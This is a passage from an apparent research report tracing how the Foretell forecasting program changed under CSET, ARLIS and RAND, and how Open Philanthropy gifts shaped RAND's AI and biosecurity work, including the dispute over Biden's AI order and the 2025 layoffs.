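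RAND took over the program in February 2024 and renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative. *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024) dates the rebranding to that month but the launch to September, when RAND's own staff began to forecast on the site. Many of the questions open in the spring of 2024 were therefore probably left over from INFER. In May 2025, RAND (2025) described the program as a methods center (a unit that supplies a technique to other researchers) within its Global and Emerging Risks division. The program had ended by August 2026.

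### The funder, the builder and Matheny

When the program's move to ARLIS became known in December 2021, at least one prominent forecaster called it probably harmful, partly because they assumed government money would replace foundation money. Open Philanthropy later gave ARLIS about $8 million for forecasting. This removed the objection, which had mistaken a change of host for a change of funder.

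Outsiders still wondered how INFER was spending its grant. The *Forecasting Newsletter for November and December 2022*, whose author belonged to a leading forecasting team, compared INFER with Metaculus, another forecasting site, which had received $5.5 million earlier that year and had visibly hired people and run more contests. INFER's rewards for forecasters stayed small. The author suggested several innocent explanations, including high university overheads, slow spending and the cost of a planned second site for government staff. If the government site did use much of the grant, the public questions would be a poor guide to INFER's work.

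RAND also received foundation money for the program. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2024) records a two-year, $3.4 million gift, awarded in August 2024, for Matheny to spend at his discretion as RAND's president. He put it toward the forecasting platform.

The funder did change internally. On February 19, 2024, Tereick (2024) announced in *New Grantmaking Program* that Open Philanthropy had made forecasting a separate grant area, after its AI governance team had previously handled forecasting grants. The announcement came ten days after the one about RAND, so a drift away from AI in 2024 could reflect the funder's new staff as well as the new host. The new team wanted forecasts that could influence high-stakes decisions, which would favor a program with government users whichever institution hosted it.

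Matheny has led two of the three hosts, CSET and RAND. He directed IARPA from 2015 to 2018, led CSET from 2019, joined the White House in 2021 and became president of RAND in July 2022. Open Philanthropy (2024) cited his record at IARPA, CSET and the White House in explaining another gift to RAND. He never worked at ARLIS and was at the White House when Foretell moved to ARLIS, so his career does little to explain that move. It does help explain why RAND would want the program. The second move returned the program to the person who led CSET when the program began, and RAND may have selected it because he already knew and presumably liked this kind of work.

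### How the method works

Foretell's designers wanted to attach numbers to questions that are too broad to forecast directly. They began with a scenario, a picture of some part of the world three to seven years ahead. They listed predictors, trends that would indicate movement toward the scenario. For each predictor they looked for several metrics, since no single metric captures a trend. The metrics were measurable over the next 3 to 18 months, and the crowd forecast only these.

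One of CSET's example scenarios was a new Cold War between the United States and China. Rising tension between the two countries is a predictor of this scenario, and violence in the South China Sea is one metric for that tension. Foretell asked several times, for different periods, whether Chinese military or other maritime forces would fire on another country's vessel there. In the version for the second half of 2021, "fires upon" meant discharging a weapon with lethal intent, which excluded water cannons, rubber bullets and ramming. The answer would be based on press reports.

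The simplest crowd forecast is the mean of the individual forecasts. If three people answer 5, 10 and 18 percent, the crowd forecast is 11 percent, which was also the real crowd's final forecast for the first half of 2021. INFER and RAND both started with the mean and planned to later give more weight to forecasters with better records.

The Brier score then measures accuracy by adding up the squared errors over the possible answers. Suppose the crowd gives 11 percent to "yes" and 89 percent to "no". If the answer is no, the score in its original form is

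(0.11 − 0)² + (0.89 − 1)² = 0.0242.

If the answer is yes, it is

(0.11 − 1)² + (0.89 − 0)² = 1.5842.

A Brier score of 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.5. The site ranked people by relative Brier score, which compares a forecaster with the crowd. Ignoring details such as daily averaging, a forecaster who had said 5 percent would score 0.005 if the answer was no, which is better than the crowd's score by about 0.019.

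CSET's analysts also projected each metric from past data and checked how far the crowd expected it to depart from the trend. In their preliminary results, the two most likely scenarios both involved rising tension between the United States and China and more Pentagon investment in AI research. The crowd expected the Pentagon to spend $441 million on AI research contracts in the second half of 2020, but the actual figure was $302.8 million, Foretell's biggest miss up to that point.

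The later hosts kept the core of this procedure, but different people supplied the broad question it starts with. INFER's *A look back at 2022 and where we're headed* (2022) described "strategic question decomposition", in which staff break a question about the next ten years or more into events that forecasters can track in the near term. RAND also used the word "decomposition".

### Who chose the questions

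At Foretell, CSET analysts and outside experts proposed scenarios and their predictors. Forecasters could suggest metrics on the site and propose whole scenarios by email. CSET's blog for the project has six scenario posts. Jack Clark, then policy director at the AI company OpenAI, wrote about how surveillance during the pandemic might strengthen authoritarian governments. Maia Nikoladze wrote about technology companies as a threat to democracy. Three of the six posts dealt mainly with China or US-China relations. Two outside writers on China, Neil Thomas and Jordan Schneider, contributed a question on whether Xi Jinping would remain head of the Communist Party.

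Russell announced that INFER's questions would now be "defined by U.S. Government policymakers" and that the results would support their decisions on policy and resources. In its first year, INFER worked with parts of the Defense Department, the intelligence community and the State Department to choose its main subjects.

INFER left more room for outsiders than the announcement suggested. In its 2022 guide, it still invited participants to suggest questions and topics, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RFI Blog*, which preserves INFER's posts, has an interview with a forecaster who had submitted a question about an international public health emergency. INFER's staff decided which questions were important enough to publish. ARLIS argued in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about using crowdsourced forecasting* that experts are needed to identify the questions, even if crowds usually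 forecast more accurately than individuals.

Officials defined the questions because INFER's designers wanted them to, not because a UARC rule required ARLIS to give them this role. Open Philanthropy's grant paid for INFER, and the Defense Department's management plan for UARCs does not cover money from outside sources. The host may well have made this choice more attractive, since ARLIS exists to serve such officials.

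RAND gave its own researchers a larger part in choosing the questions. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) describes requests from RAND researchers and the policymakers they support, which the forecasting staff broke into questions after working out what the person wanted to know. INFER's version had told participants that they could help by suggesting questions or topics. RAND changed this sentence to say that they could invite friends and follow the blog. Forecasters may still have been able to send in ideas, but RAND no longer advertised this.

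Control over the questions passed from CSET's analysts and their outside contributors to government staff under INFER, and then to a combination of in-house analysts and government clients at RAND. RAND's researchers proposed many of the subjects, as CSET's had, so control did not move steadily from scholars to officials.

In the RAND program's projects for 2024, one RAND team asked for forecasts about Russian propaganda and the 2025 German elections. Another studied whether China could build its own advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips, and compared the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND analysts. Researchers studying Africa planned to use the forecasts in public commentaries. A government client wanted estimates of global security risks, and forecasting questions for a project on engineered pandemics were due to start in 2025.

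RAND could also direct forecasters' work after it had posted the questions. Its 50 "Pro Forecasters", the paid participants with the best records, worked on monthly topics that stakeholders considered a priority. RAND hired six of them to advise its analysts directly.

### Readers and stated goals

Foretell was meant from the start to connect forecasts with the questions "most relevant to policymakers", but CSET also invited visitors to use the site for their own policy analyses and made its briefs public. INFER narrowed the stated audience to the US government, and RAND added its own analysts to that audience.

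| | Foretell at CSET | INFER at ARLIS | RAND Forecasting Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposed subjects | CSET analysts, outside experts and forecasters | Mainly US officials, with suggestions from forecasters | RAND researchers and the officials they support |
| Named audience | Policymakers, experts and visitors doing their own analysis | US government policymakers | RAND analysts, policymakers, the intelligence community and "warfighters" |
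| Stated goal | Link near-term data to broad policy questions | Give early warning and directly inform decisions | Add forecasts to RAND's research and support "U.S. decision advantage" |
| Main products | Public scenarios and briefs | Quarterly reports, alerts and a public site | Forecasts for research projects and government clients |

INFER's reports included forecasters' reasons, which its government readers valued at least as much as the probabilities. During 2022 it sent them alerts on protests in Russia, chip factories in Europe, the Italian election and Chinese chip production. INFER's *Looking back* (2023) describes workshops in which experts from inside and outside the defense and intelligence agencies worked out how to track Iran's nuclear program and influence on armed groups. Foretell had interviewed people who deal with the government, but it had no regular service like this.

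The host also gave the program an audience. ARLIS ran a seminar called the Phoenix Challenge for the Pentagon's policy office. In 2023 the seminar's attendees and INFER's forecasters answered the same six questions about AI and misinformation, and INFER reported that its forecasters expected slower change than the attendees did. The comparison then informed discussion at the seminar. Foretell probably could not have reached that audience so easily from Georgetown.

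The change in values is less certain. INFER framed its first subjects as tests of US competitiveness. RAND's topic page, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence*, is about whether the US advantage in AI will grow or diminish, and the lithography project was meant to inform a strategy for US leadership. In these texts the goal is national advantage, whereas in two of Foretell's six scenarios, on surveillance and on the power of technology companies, the concern was the health of democracy. But mission statements are weak evidence of values, and so are forecasting questions, since people would want to know how likely a war over Taiwan is whether they hoped to prevent it or to win it. RAND's work on democratic governance in Africa also doesn't fit the view that national advantage replaced every other concern.

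### Topics before and after the moves

Two lists of open Foretell questions survive from 2021. The spring list yields 25 questions and the later one has 42, with six appearing in both. For INFER, the RAND Forecasting Initiative site preserved part of one forecaster's record, with 17 scores on questions that ended between September 2023 and June 2024. These scores cover 16 questions, because two are for the same question about Taiwan in different months.

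In the tallies below, a question counts as technology if its answer depends on AI, computing, chips, technology companies or the people who work for them. It counts as conflict and foreign politics if its answer depends on armed force, diplomacy or who governs a foreign country. A question that fits both counts as technology, and one that fits neither counts as "other".

| List | Technology | Conflict and foreign politics | Other | Total |
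|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foretell, spring 2021 | 17 | 4 | 4 | 25 |
| Foretell, later in 2021 | 22 | 9 | 11 | 42 |
| INFER, one forecaster, 2023–24 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 16 |

The share of questions about technology fell from 68 percent to 52 percent within 2021, before the program first changed hosts. Among the INFER questions it was 31 percent, while the share about conflict and foreign politics rose to 63 percent. Those questions covered the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, Iranian attacks on US forces, and the fall of leaders in Russia, Iran and Peru, among other topics. The technology questions were about generative AI, such as whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 in 2023 and whether social media companies would label posts written by AI.

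The INFER row is much weaker evidence than the other two. The forecaster chose which questions to answer, so their interests affect the count. The record also includes only scored questions, and a question about a ceasefire next month gets a score sooner than one about chip exports over the coming year. Both problems could make conflict look more prominent than it was on the site.

INFER's announcements suggest that the shift was not immediate. Between June and November 2022, INFER introduced five batches of new questions on its blog: two about AI, two about fuels and materials made with synthetic biology, and one about quantum computing. It also followed politics that year, issuing alerts on Russia and Italy, but the subjects it announced remained technical. In its review of 2023, INFER reported the Iran workshops and said it covered the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. By then the program had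 been at ARLIS for well over a year and had not yet moved to RAND.

The counts do not include the questions that RAND itself posted. In 2024, the RAND Forecasting Initiative listed five topics, of which three were about conflict or diplomacy and two were AI and other science and technology. At least one of these topics, Iran, continued INFER's work. INFER's participant guide asked people to forecast events in "science and technology trends and geopolitics", but the same passage in RAND's version mentioned only geopolitics. The 21 questions in a student contest that RAND ran with Metaculus covered subjects such as North Korean nuclear tests, coups in Africa and Russian economic growth.

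Some text published under RAND's name does not reliably indicate RAND's plans. A page on the RAND Forecasting Initiative site still listed synthetic biology questions as "coming soon", although INFER had launched that topic in August 2022. The page also listed climate change questions as forthcoming. In January 2022, Russell had named the effects of climate change as one of the first subjects, but the site's later list of topics omits climate, though INFER did ask about biofuels and renewable energy.

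Much also stayed the same. Foretell asked about Pentagon spending on AI, exports of chipmaking equipment to China and Chinese military action. Under RAND, the program still asked about Chinese chipmaking and AI, and RAND's government client wanted forecasts on the South China Sea, the subject of one of Foretell's first examples. Older topics also stayed in the site's menus, including one labeled "Formerly on Foretell".

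Each of the two Foretell lists includes four questions about AI ethics in company press releases, antitrust suits, organized protest or union membership among technology workers, and privacy. None of the 16 later INFER questions covers these subjects, though several concern the honest labeling of AI content. Sixteen questions are too few to show that the subjects disappeared, and INFER also ran a challenge in 2023 on generative AI and its effects on society. If a full count confirmed the gap, it would be a candidate for undone science, and unions and privacy groups would be among those with a reason to want the forecasts.

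### War, users and other explanations

Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, less than four weeks after Russell formally announced the move to ARLIS. The war between Israel and Hamas began in October 2023. Any platform that forecasts world events would have posted more questions about conflict in these years, so INFER's host may have had little to do with the rise there.

Other platforms took up the war without a defense research center to prompt them. Forecasters on Metaculus were discussing a possible invasion in January 2022, and a new betting site called Insight Prediction opened a market on it. The *Forecasting Newsletter* for late 2022 mentions a continuing series called "Russia Punished" on the platform Hypermind and a Swift Centre report on Russian nuclear use.

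The closest comparison is RANGE, which the Bertelsmann foundations launched in 2022 with Cultivate Labs, the company that ran INFER's site, to forecast relations between Europe and the United States. Its questions covered rivalry with China, trade, climate change, democracy and geopolitics. A foundation-hosted program with the same software therefore covered many of the same topics as INFER. But RANGE began as a geopolitical project, so it can't show how a technology platform would have changed without a move. Counts of questions by topic on Metaculus or Hypermind for 2021 and 2023 would be better evidence. If the share of questions about conflict rose as much there as at INFER, the host probably added nothing to INFER's increase.

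The war explanation works less well for Iran. Foretell had asked whether the United States would return to the 2015 nuclear deal, but INFER built a set of indicators around Iran's nuclear program and its support for armed groups, with help from defense and intelligence experts. A public platform might well have asked more about Iran in late 2023, but it would have been less likely to hold workshops on the subject for government analysts. The Iran work is the clearest case of a topic that followed from the program's new users.

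Those users were not entirely new, however. In August 2021, while still at Georgetown, Foretell ran a project on the relationship between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley. CSET interviewed and surveyed 17 stakeholders and divided them into those who expected the relationship to improve and those who expected it to stay the same or get worse. Nearly 400 forecasters then made more than 2,700 forecasts on related metrics. The two groups of stakeholders differed most clearly on public confidence in the military, the revenue of large technology companies, and the value of those companies' defense contracts. On all three metrics, the forecasters agreed with the group that expected no improvement.

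The project influenced Foretell's questions. In the spring of 2021, two of the 25 questions were about the US military, both on Pentagon funding for AI. In the later list, eight of the 42 were, including questions about defense contracts, employee protests against military work and the use of autonomous drones to kill. Foretell's focus on the military therefore grew before a Pentagon-funded center became its host, which is roughly the pattern that selection predicts. The date of the first talks with ARLIS is unknown, which weakens the case, because CSET might have chosen the subject with a new host in mind.

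CSET's reasons for the project also show that it already wanted government users. In its report on the project, CSET regretted that crowd forecasting had "yet to find a regular home in the policymaker tool kit", and in an earlier brief it had hoped that a larger version of Foretell would make policymaking more evidence-based. CSET later described INFER as a larger program to support US government decisions, so the move gave the founders much of what they had asked for.

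The move to ARLIS therefore probably mainly changed who set the questions and which officials received the answers. It also sped up a turn toward government that had begun at Georgetown. The evidence that it changed the balance of topics is much weaker. RAND's effect on topics is even harder to detect, because the interest in conflict began before RAND became the host.

All of this concerns the public site. INFER was planning a government-wide site for 2023, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) wrote that the program had hoped to expand to classified sites. Officials who could ask their most sensitive questions on other sites would have had less reason to ask them on the public one, so the public list of questions could understate a shift toward defense work.

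### The program's end

On March 30, 2026, Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund, the successor to the grant program that had supported the move to RAND. It said it would still make key forecasting grants through other funds, including its fund for work on transformative AI. The two-year gift to RAND dated from August 2024, so it would have run out around August 2026, after the program had ended.

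Without a statement from RAND or Coefficient Giving, outsiders cannot tell whether the RAND Forecasting Initiative lost its funding, lost its users or ended for some other reason. The timing suggests a loss of funding, but the archive that the program left online gives neither a reason nor a date for the closure, and Coefficient Giving's notice does not mention RAND. Even after the fund closed, another fund could have made a new grant, and RAND had government clients who might have paid for the program.

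Participation figures are only weak evidence of how the change of host affected the program. INFER recorded more than 33,000 forecasts in 2022 and about 30 percent more in 2023, or roughly 43,000. The 2024 total, which includes January under INFER, was 32,565. The number of countries represented fell from 85 to 66 over the same year. A smaller public crowd might have mattered little to RAND, which mainly wanted to help its own researchers, and the program still planned to expand when it published the 2024 figures.

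The archive's final totals are 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 409 published questions over seven seasons. It has 298 scored questions, each with its answer and a record of how the crowd's forecast moved. A researcher could code all of these by topic and date, which would greatly improve on the small lists used here but would miss the 111 unscored questions. The program's yearly counts don't solve this. It reported 115 questions for 2023 and 124 for 2024, and its paid forecasters alone worked on 233 in 2022. Those figures add up to more than the archive's total for all seven seasons, probably because some questions stayed open across two years and were counted twice.

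Forecasters also wrote 183,752 explanations of their forecasts. The archive counts them but does not list them among the material it preserves.

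## Grant records: foundation money inside RAND

The forecasting gift was one of the smaller gifts RAND received from Open Philanthropy. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, made at least nine gifts to RAND between 2023 and 2025, mostly for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND's largest clients are defense and security agencies, so these gifts are a chance to study influence in the opposite direction, namely whether a foundation can change a host that has long served the military.

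### The gifts since 2022

Open Philanthropy announced most of the gifts on its website, usually in a short notice stating the amount and how RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had decided to use it.

| Award date | Amount | Purpose | Who directed the spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Start a technology policy training program and a research fund | Matheny |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training program, research fund, RAND's graduate school and a new China center | Matheny |
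| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training program and research fund | Matheny |
| July 2024 | $5 million | "Emerging Technology Initiatives" | Not stated |
| August 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Matheny |
| August 2024 | $3.4 million over two years | Forecasting platform | Matheny |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four purposes as in October 2023 | Matheny |
| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Canary, a project that tests advanced AI systems | Not stated |
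| No date given | $14 million | Biosecurity research and training | Matheny |
| **Total** | **$59.4 million** | | |

The date of the $5 million gift is an inference. Open Philanthropy listed the gift without a date, but in its notice for the $6 million gift it mentioned its "July 2024 support", which is presumably the $5 million gift. The entry for Canary comes from Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, which reproduces the funder's description.

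Several records describe the same money because Good Ventures, the foundation that funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, has its own pages for most of these gifts. For example, Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* and Open Philanthropy's notice of the $5.5 million describe the same gift.

Canary's funding is harder to count. RAND runs Canary with METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for Canary from a group of donors. About $17 million of that would go to METR, leaving about $21 million for RAND. Open Philanthropy's $10 million may be part of this sum or an addition to it, so the table leaves out the Audacious Project's money.

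Tax filings provide a rough check. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a profile compiled from filings for 2020 to 2024, lists $39.3 million from Good Ventures to RAND, all in 2023 and 2024. The dated gifts from those two years total $32.9 million, and payments toward the biosecurity gift probably explain the difference. The filings also suggest that the money started after Matheny became president in July 2022, which makes his effect on RAND hard to separate from the foundation's.

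### A small share of revenue

The nine gifts average just under $20 million a year over RAND's three fiscal years from October 2022 to September 2025. RAND's *How We're Funded* reports fiscal 2025 revenue of $469.7 million, net of subcontracts and RAND-initiated research. RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* give an audited figure of $555.7 million, which includes investment gains. The gifts' yearly average is about 4 percent of either figure. The Army, the Air Force, the defense secretary's office, and other national security agencies provided $184.9 million in fiscal 2025 alone, about three times the total of all nine gifts.

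A donor's share of RAND's total revenue is a poor measure of what that donor can change, because most of the revenue comes from contracts that specify a study and a completion date. A president who wants to start a new line of research needs money that isn't committed to a client's project, and RAND used to have little of it. In 2020, only $9.9 million of its revenue came from philanthropic contributions, according to *How the RAND Corporation Became One of Philanthropy's Most Important Partners*.

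In fiscal 2024, RAND recorded $32.7 million in contributions from all donors. The table lists $27.4 million in Open Philanthropy gifts dated that fiscal year. If RAND booked all of them as contributions, the foundation supplied more than four-fifths of the total. Its share probably fell in fiscal 2025, when contributions reached $96.7 million and the table lists only $12.5 million in gifts. However, one donor, whom RAND does not name, accounted for about 68 percent of the money that donors had promised but not yet paid.

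### Spending at the president's discretion

RAND acknowledges in its FAQ that its research topics and questions are "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests". Gifts are supposed to be an exception, and RAND uses them for projects that are too new or too urgent for its usual clients.

Seven of the nine gifts were "to be spent at the discretion of" Matheny, in those or nearly the same words. RAND's president chooses the projects for such gifts. The donor does not order a report or, as far as the notices indicate, approve one. RAND's list of unrestricted gifts for fiscal 2025 also includes money that Coefficient Giving recommended. Other foundation grants come with conditions. A funder may set performance targets, limit how RAND uses the money and take it back if RAND fails to meet the terms. At the end of fiscal 2025, RAND had $20.4 million in conditional awards from foundations and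 other nongovernmental sources that it could not yet count as revenue.

The public notice would not have prevented Matheny from moving the $6 million for the Technology and Security Policy Center to a study of housing, although the gift agreement might have. The foundation could still have declined to give again. It made eight dated gifts in 29 months, most without a stated term, so it had frequent chances to look at what RAND had done with the previous one.

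Matheny's choices have also been easy to predict. The allocation in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* repeats the four purposes from October 2023 word for word. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the foundation's grantmaking on AI governance, recommended at least four of the AI gifts. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who led its biosecurity work, recommended the one that Matheny spent on biosecurity. The simplest explanation is that the foundation and Matheny wanted the same things, so the foundation didn't need a contract to get them.

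This discretion belongs to RAND's president, so an analyst who wants to study something with gift money has to persuade Matheny or the managers he gave it to. The gifts therefore make RAND more independent of its clients, but they don't necessarily give its staff more say over what they study.

The Canary gift seems narrower than the earlier ones. Its description has no clause about Matheny's discretion and names a single project, which aims to develop ways of evaluating AI systems, test systems for dangerous capabilities and share the findings. The foundation may have become more specific as RAND's programs took shape, though one gift doesn't establish a trend.

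### What the money built

The April 2023 notice is the clearest evidence that the foundation changed RAND. Matheny used the gift to "launch two new initiatives", the training program and the research fund, so neither existed before. At least three later gifts also supported both.

The training program probably matters more in the long run than any single study. It pays for fellowships in technology policy, and fellows who stay at RAND or join the government bring their interests to their work there. Two of the gifts also supported RAND's graduate school, which now offers master's degrees in national security policy and technology policy.

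The $6 million gift went to the Technology and Security Policy Center. RAND has since combined that center's work with that of the Meselson Center, which studied biological risks, in a new Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). RAND calls the two older centers the first in its Global and Emerging Risks division. According to RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026), the division also included a center on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most mental work), the China center and, in March 2026, the forecasting program.

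The division also includes research on decision-making under deep uncertainty, a field in which RAND had worked for many years before these gifts. Other donors on RAND's list for fiscal 2025 include Longview and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded many AI safety groups. Unspent money that donors had set aside for the division grew from $8.6 million in September 2024 to $18.6 million a year later.

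The gift-funded AI work is almost certainly outside RAND's four FFRDCs, since RAND's description of them does not mention the Global and Emerging Risks division. CAST's researchers start much of their own work and donors pay for it, so no defense official has to approve a gift-funded study. Staff are less separate than funding and approval, because CAST draws on researchers from across RAND.

In January 2026, RAND (2026) announced that Jim Mitre, who had led the division, would become chief research officer and set priorities for all of RAND's research in the United States. Mitre had spent more than a decade at the Defense Department and had directed a defense program at RAND before he led the division. His successor, Matan Chorev, came from the State Department's policy planning staff. Foundations paid for much of the division's work, but its leaders had made their careers in national security,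 so Mitre's promotion doesn't by itself show that a foundation-backed unit gained influence over the whole institution.

### AI research under gifts and defense contracts

If the foundation has changed what RAND studies, the division's AI work should differ from RAND's AI work for defense sponsors. Public lists from 2025 and 2026 allow a small comparison.

The defense side of the sample consists of all ten titles that name AI or language models in RAND's *All Publications*, a list of 100 recent titles from the National Security Research Division. That division houses the FFRDC for the defense secretary's office. The other side consists of CAST's eight research areas and RAND's *Canary*, the project's public description. The research areas describe planned work, so they are not quite the same kind of evidence as the titles of finished publications.

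| | CAST and Canary | AI titles from the National Security Research Division |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | Computing power, energy, security of advanced models, misuse of AI in biology, pandemics, "mirror life", technology law | Buying generative AI, export controls, chemical and biological defense, Chinese AI exports, AI security, materials research |
| Named readers | Policymakers, AI developers and researchers | The Defense Department, in two titles |
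| Stated goals | Safer AI, less misuse, stronger deterrence, resilience to biological disasters | Better "influence activities" in one title; most titles state no goal |

Only the defense titles cover the military's own use of AI. Two of the ten are about how the department should buy generative AI for "influence activities", meaning efforts to shape what foreign audiences believe and do. None of CAST's areas is about military purchasing. CAST studies mirror life, which none of the 100 defense titles mentions. Mirror life is a possible form of life built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules, and it could endanger people, animals and plants.

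The two sides overlap on security. CAST studies how to protect advanced AI systems, and the defense list includes an AI security guide with a tool for assessing risks. Both sides also cover AI and biological threats. CAST's aims for that work include preventing misuse and strengthening deterrence, which would also suit a report for the Pentagon. RAND says its whole Global and Emerging Risks division helps decision-makers with the "national security and geopolitical implications" of AI and other changes. RAND therefore presents its work on catastrophic risk, the foundation's concern, partly in the language it already used for its government clients.

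The four AI reports at the top of Longterm Wiki's list of RAND publications cover the same mixture of topics. One evaluates technical options for countering a rogue AI, and another considers how to secure the most advanced models. A third discusses a US national strategy for AI, and the fourth, which Mitre co-wrote, discusses the race to build artificial general intelligence. None of the four is among the 100 titles from the National Security Research Division, so they may have come from Mitre's division, but the list does not include their division.

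The differences may have an innocent explanation. If RAND uses gifts as it says it does, for subjects that clients will not yet pay for, the two sides should differ by design. Defense officials might later become interested in some of those subjects and fund them. The defense list already includes a research agenda on what AI means for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defense. Gift-funded work could have prompted a sponsor to ask for it, or the sponsor could have had the idea independently. The dates of each division's first studies on the subject and the original request for the agenda would help show which happened.

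The sample gives little support to the idea that the foundation displaced RAND's defense research. Ninety of the 100 titles do not mention AI and cover familiar subjects such as alliances, military pay, ship repair and security clearances. A critic who calls this agenda capture would have to show that RAND dropped other questions because of the grants. These records mostly show that the foundation's money added new questions to RAND's existing work, at least while RAND's total revenue was growing.

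### The dispute over Biden's AI order

The most serious public challenge to this arrangement came in December 2023, when Politico reported that RAND had played a key part in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI. The order, signed on October 30, required companies to report to the government on their most powerful models, including the results of safety tests. Politico noted that these requirements closely matched the priorities of Open Philanthropy, which had given RAND more than $15 million that year. That figure is consistent with the grant records, which list two gifts in 2023 totaling $16 million.

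Politico based its account on an AI researcher who knew about the drafting and on a recording of a RAND staff meeting. At the meeting, an employee questioned RAND's ties to Open Philanthropy and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. The employee thought these ties were hard to reconcile with RAND's reputation for objectivity. Matheny replied that it would be irresponsible for RAND not to study such risks, especially when policymakers were asking it to. RAND's spokesman confirmed that its staff had advised the government on the order, and said that RAND existed to share research and expertise with policymakers.

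In the same month, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was setting up a new body for AI safety and planned to fund outside research. Press reports named RAND as a likely partner. The committee's leaders asked how the institute would choose whom to fund. They also doubted the quality of much AI safety research, which they thought received too little scrutiny from outside experts. Their complaint was about the institute's process and the research field more than about any wrongdoing by RAND.

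The critics had good reason to ask about the money. RAND had used the April gift to create a fund for information that policymakers need about emerging technology, and advice on an executive order fits that description closely. The October gift is weaker evidence because Open Philanthropy awarded it in the month Biden signed the order, so it can hardly have paid for much of the work behind it.

RAND's reply is also partly convincing. If officials at the White House and in the security agencies asked for the advice, RAND was doing what it does every day for the Army. Given his earlier career, Matheny might well have recommended similar rules without the gifts. But the reply doesn't address the employee's main worry. Even when officials request a study, a donor's money can affect who is available to write it and which risks that person takes most seriously.

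The public records do not show whether the gifts changed what RAND recommended. Finding out would require RAND's drafts, the officials' requests and some idea of what RAND's staff would have proposed with other funding. The gift notices do not mention the order. They show that RAND had foundation money for this kind of advice, and Politico's reporting showed that RAND gave such advice.

The order had used the amount of computation in a model's training to decide which companies had to report. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but CAST still studies how governments can use computing power as a tool of AI policy. A research program that only followed official requests might have dropped the subject. CAST's continued work on it suggests that donors or RAND's own staff wanted it to continue.

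### Layoffs and the end of gun policy research

RAND's finances worsened in fiscal 2025. Revenue from contracts and grants stayed almost flat at about $426 million, while expenses rose from $464.5 million to $544.4 million. The part of the budget that donors had not restricted went from a surplus of $26.8 million to a deficit of $13.3 million, before some smaller adjustments. Contributions nearly tripled in the same year, but RAND could not use most of the new money to fill the gap because donors had reserved it for particular purposes or later years.

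In October 2025, three weeks after the fiscal year ended, RAND cut 192 jobs. Casuso (2025) reported in *RAND Lays Off Local Workers* that 73 of them were among the roughly 800 jobs at the Santa Monica headquarters. The total was more than 11 percent of RAND's workforce, according to Briefly's *California-based RAND Corp. cuts 11% of its workforce*. RAND's spokesman said the cuts returned staffing to the level of a few years earlier but did not give a reason for them.

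That comparison with earlier years matters because RAND had grown quickly. InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, lists RAND's revenue as $356.2 million in fiscal 2022 and $469.7 million in fiscal 2025. Some of the layoffs may have reversed hiring that RAND could no longer afford, regardless of what the employees studied.

The Santa Monica cuts included seven policy analysts, five policy researchers, five behavioral or social scientists and three engineers. These titles do not show which research subjects lost staff, because a policy analyst at RAND might work on schools, missiles or AI. It is therefore unknown whether the division with the most foundation money for AI lost fewer people than the rest.

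The end of RAND's gun policy research is easier to interpret. In early 2026, RAND ended two programs: Gun Policy in America, which had reviewed the evidence on gun laws for about a decade, and the National Collaborative on Gun Violence Research, which had put more than $33 million into 74 projects around the country. Andrew Morral, who led both, gave several reasons in an interview in The Trace, which the Association of Health Care Journalists summarized. He said that federal cuts had left more researchers competing for philanthropic money, and that some philanthropies had become reluctant to fund gun research in the current political climate.

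Philanthropy was central to both gun research and AI research, so dependence on government money does not explain why gun research lost out. The difference was that donors to AI research kept giving, while donors to gun research became harder to find. Federal cuts in other areas also mattered, because they increased competition for the gifts that gun research needed.

The closures also test what presidential discretion means in practice. In principle, Matheny could have used some of Coefficient Giving's unrestricted money to keep a smaller gun program running. RAND has not said whether he considered it. If he did, he would have had to weigh the needs of a subject with few willing donors against the risk of disappointing a donor that had given tens of millions of dollars for AI and biosecurity, even if no one at the foundation objected.

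Two closed programs are too few to support a general rule about which subjects survive. A better test would compare every program RAND ended after October 2025 with the programs that continued, noting each one's main source of money. If AI work survived mainly where donors paid for it, the gifts probably protected it. If defense-funded AI work survived just as well, demand for the subject would be a better explanation.

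RAND published its last review of the science of gun policy on January 29, 2026. It covers 207 studies and 18 types of law. The review and the program's databases remain free to read.

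## Organizations' own accounts: AI policy groups that left universities or government

The forecasting program and RAND both worked close to defense officials. If their output focused more on national security, readers cannot tell how much the host contributed, because the whole field may have shifted the same way. Groups that changed hosts without joining a defense center are therefore a useful comparison. If they also began to write about security, or to address officials instead of scholars, a defense host is not the only possible cause.

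The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) left the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2021, and Oxford closed FHI in April 2024. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, had separated from New York University by mid-2022. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created, reached the end of its mandate in October 2021. Its chair, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, started the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) the same week.

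### The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford

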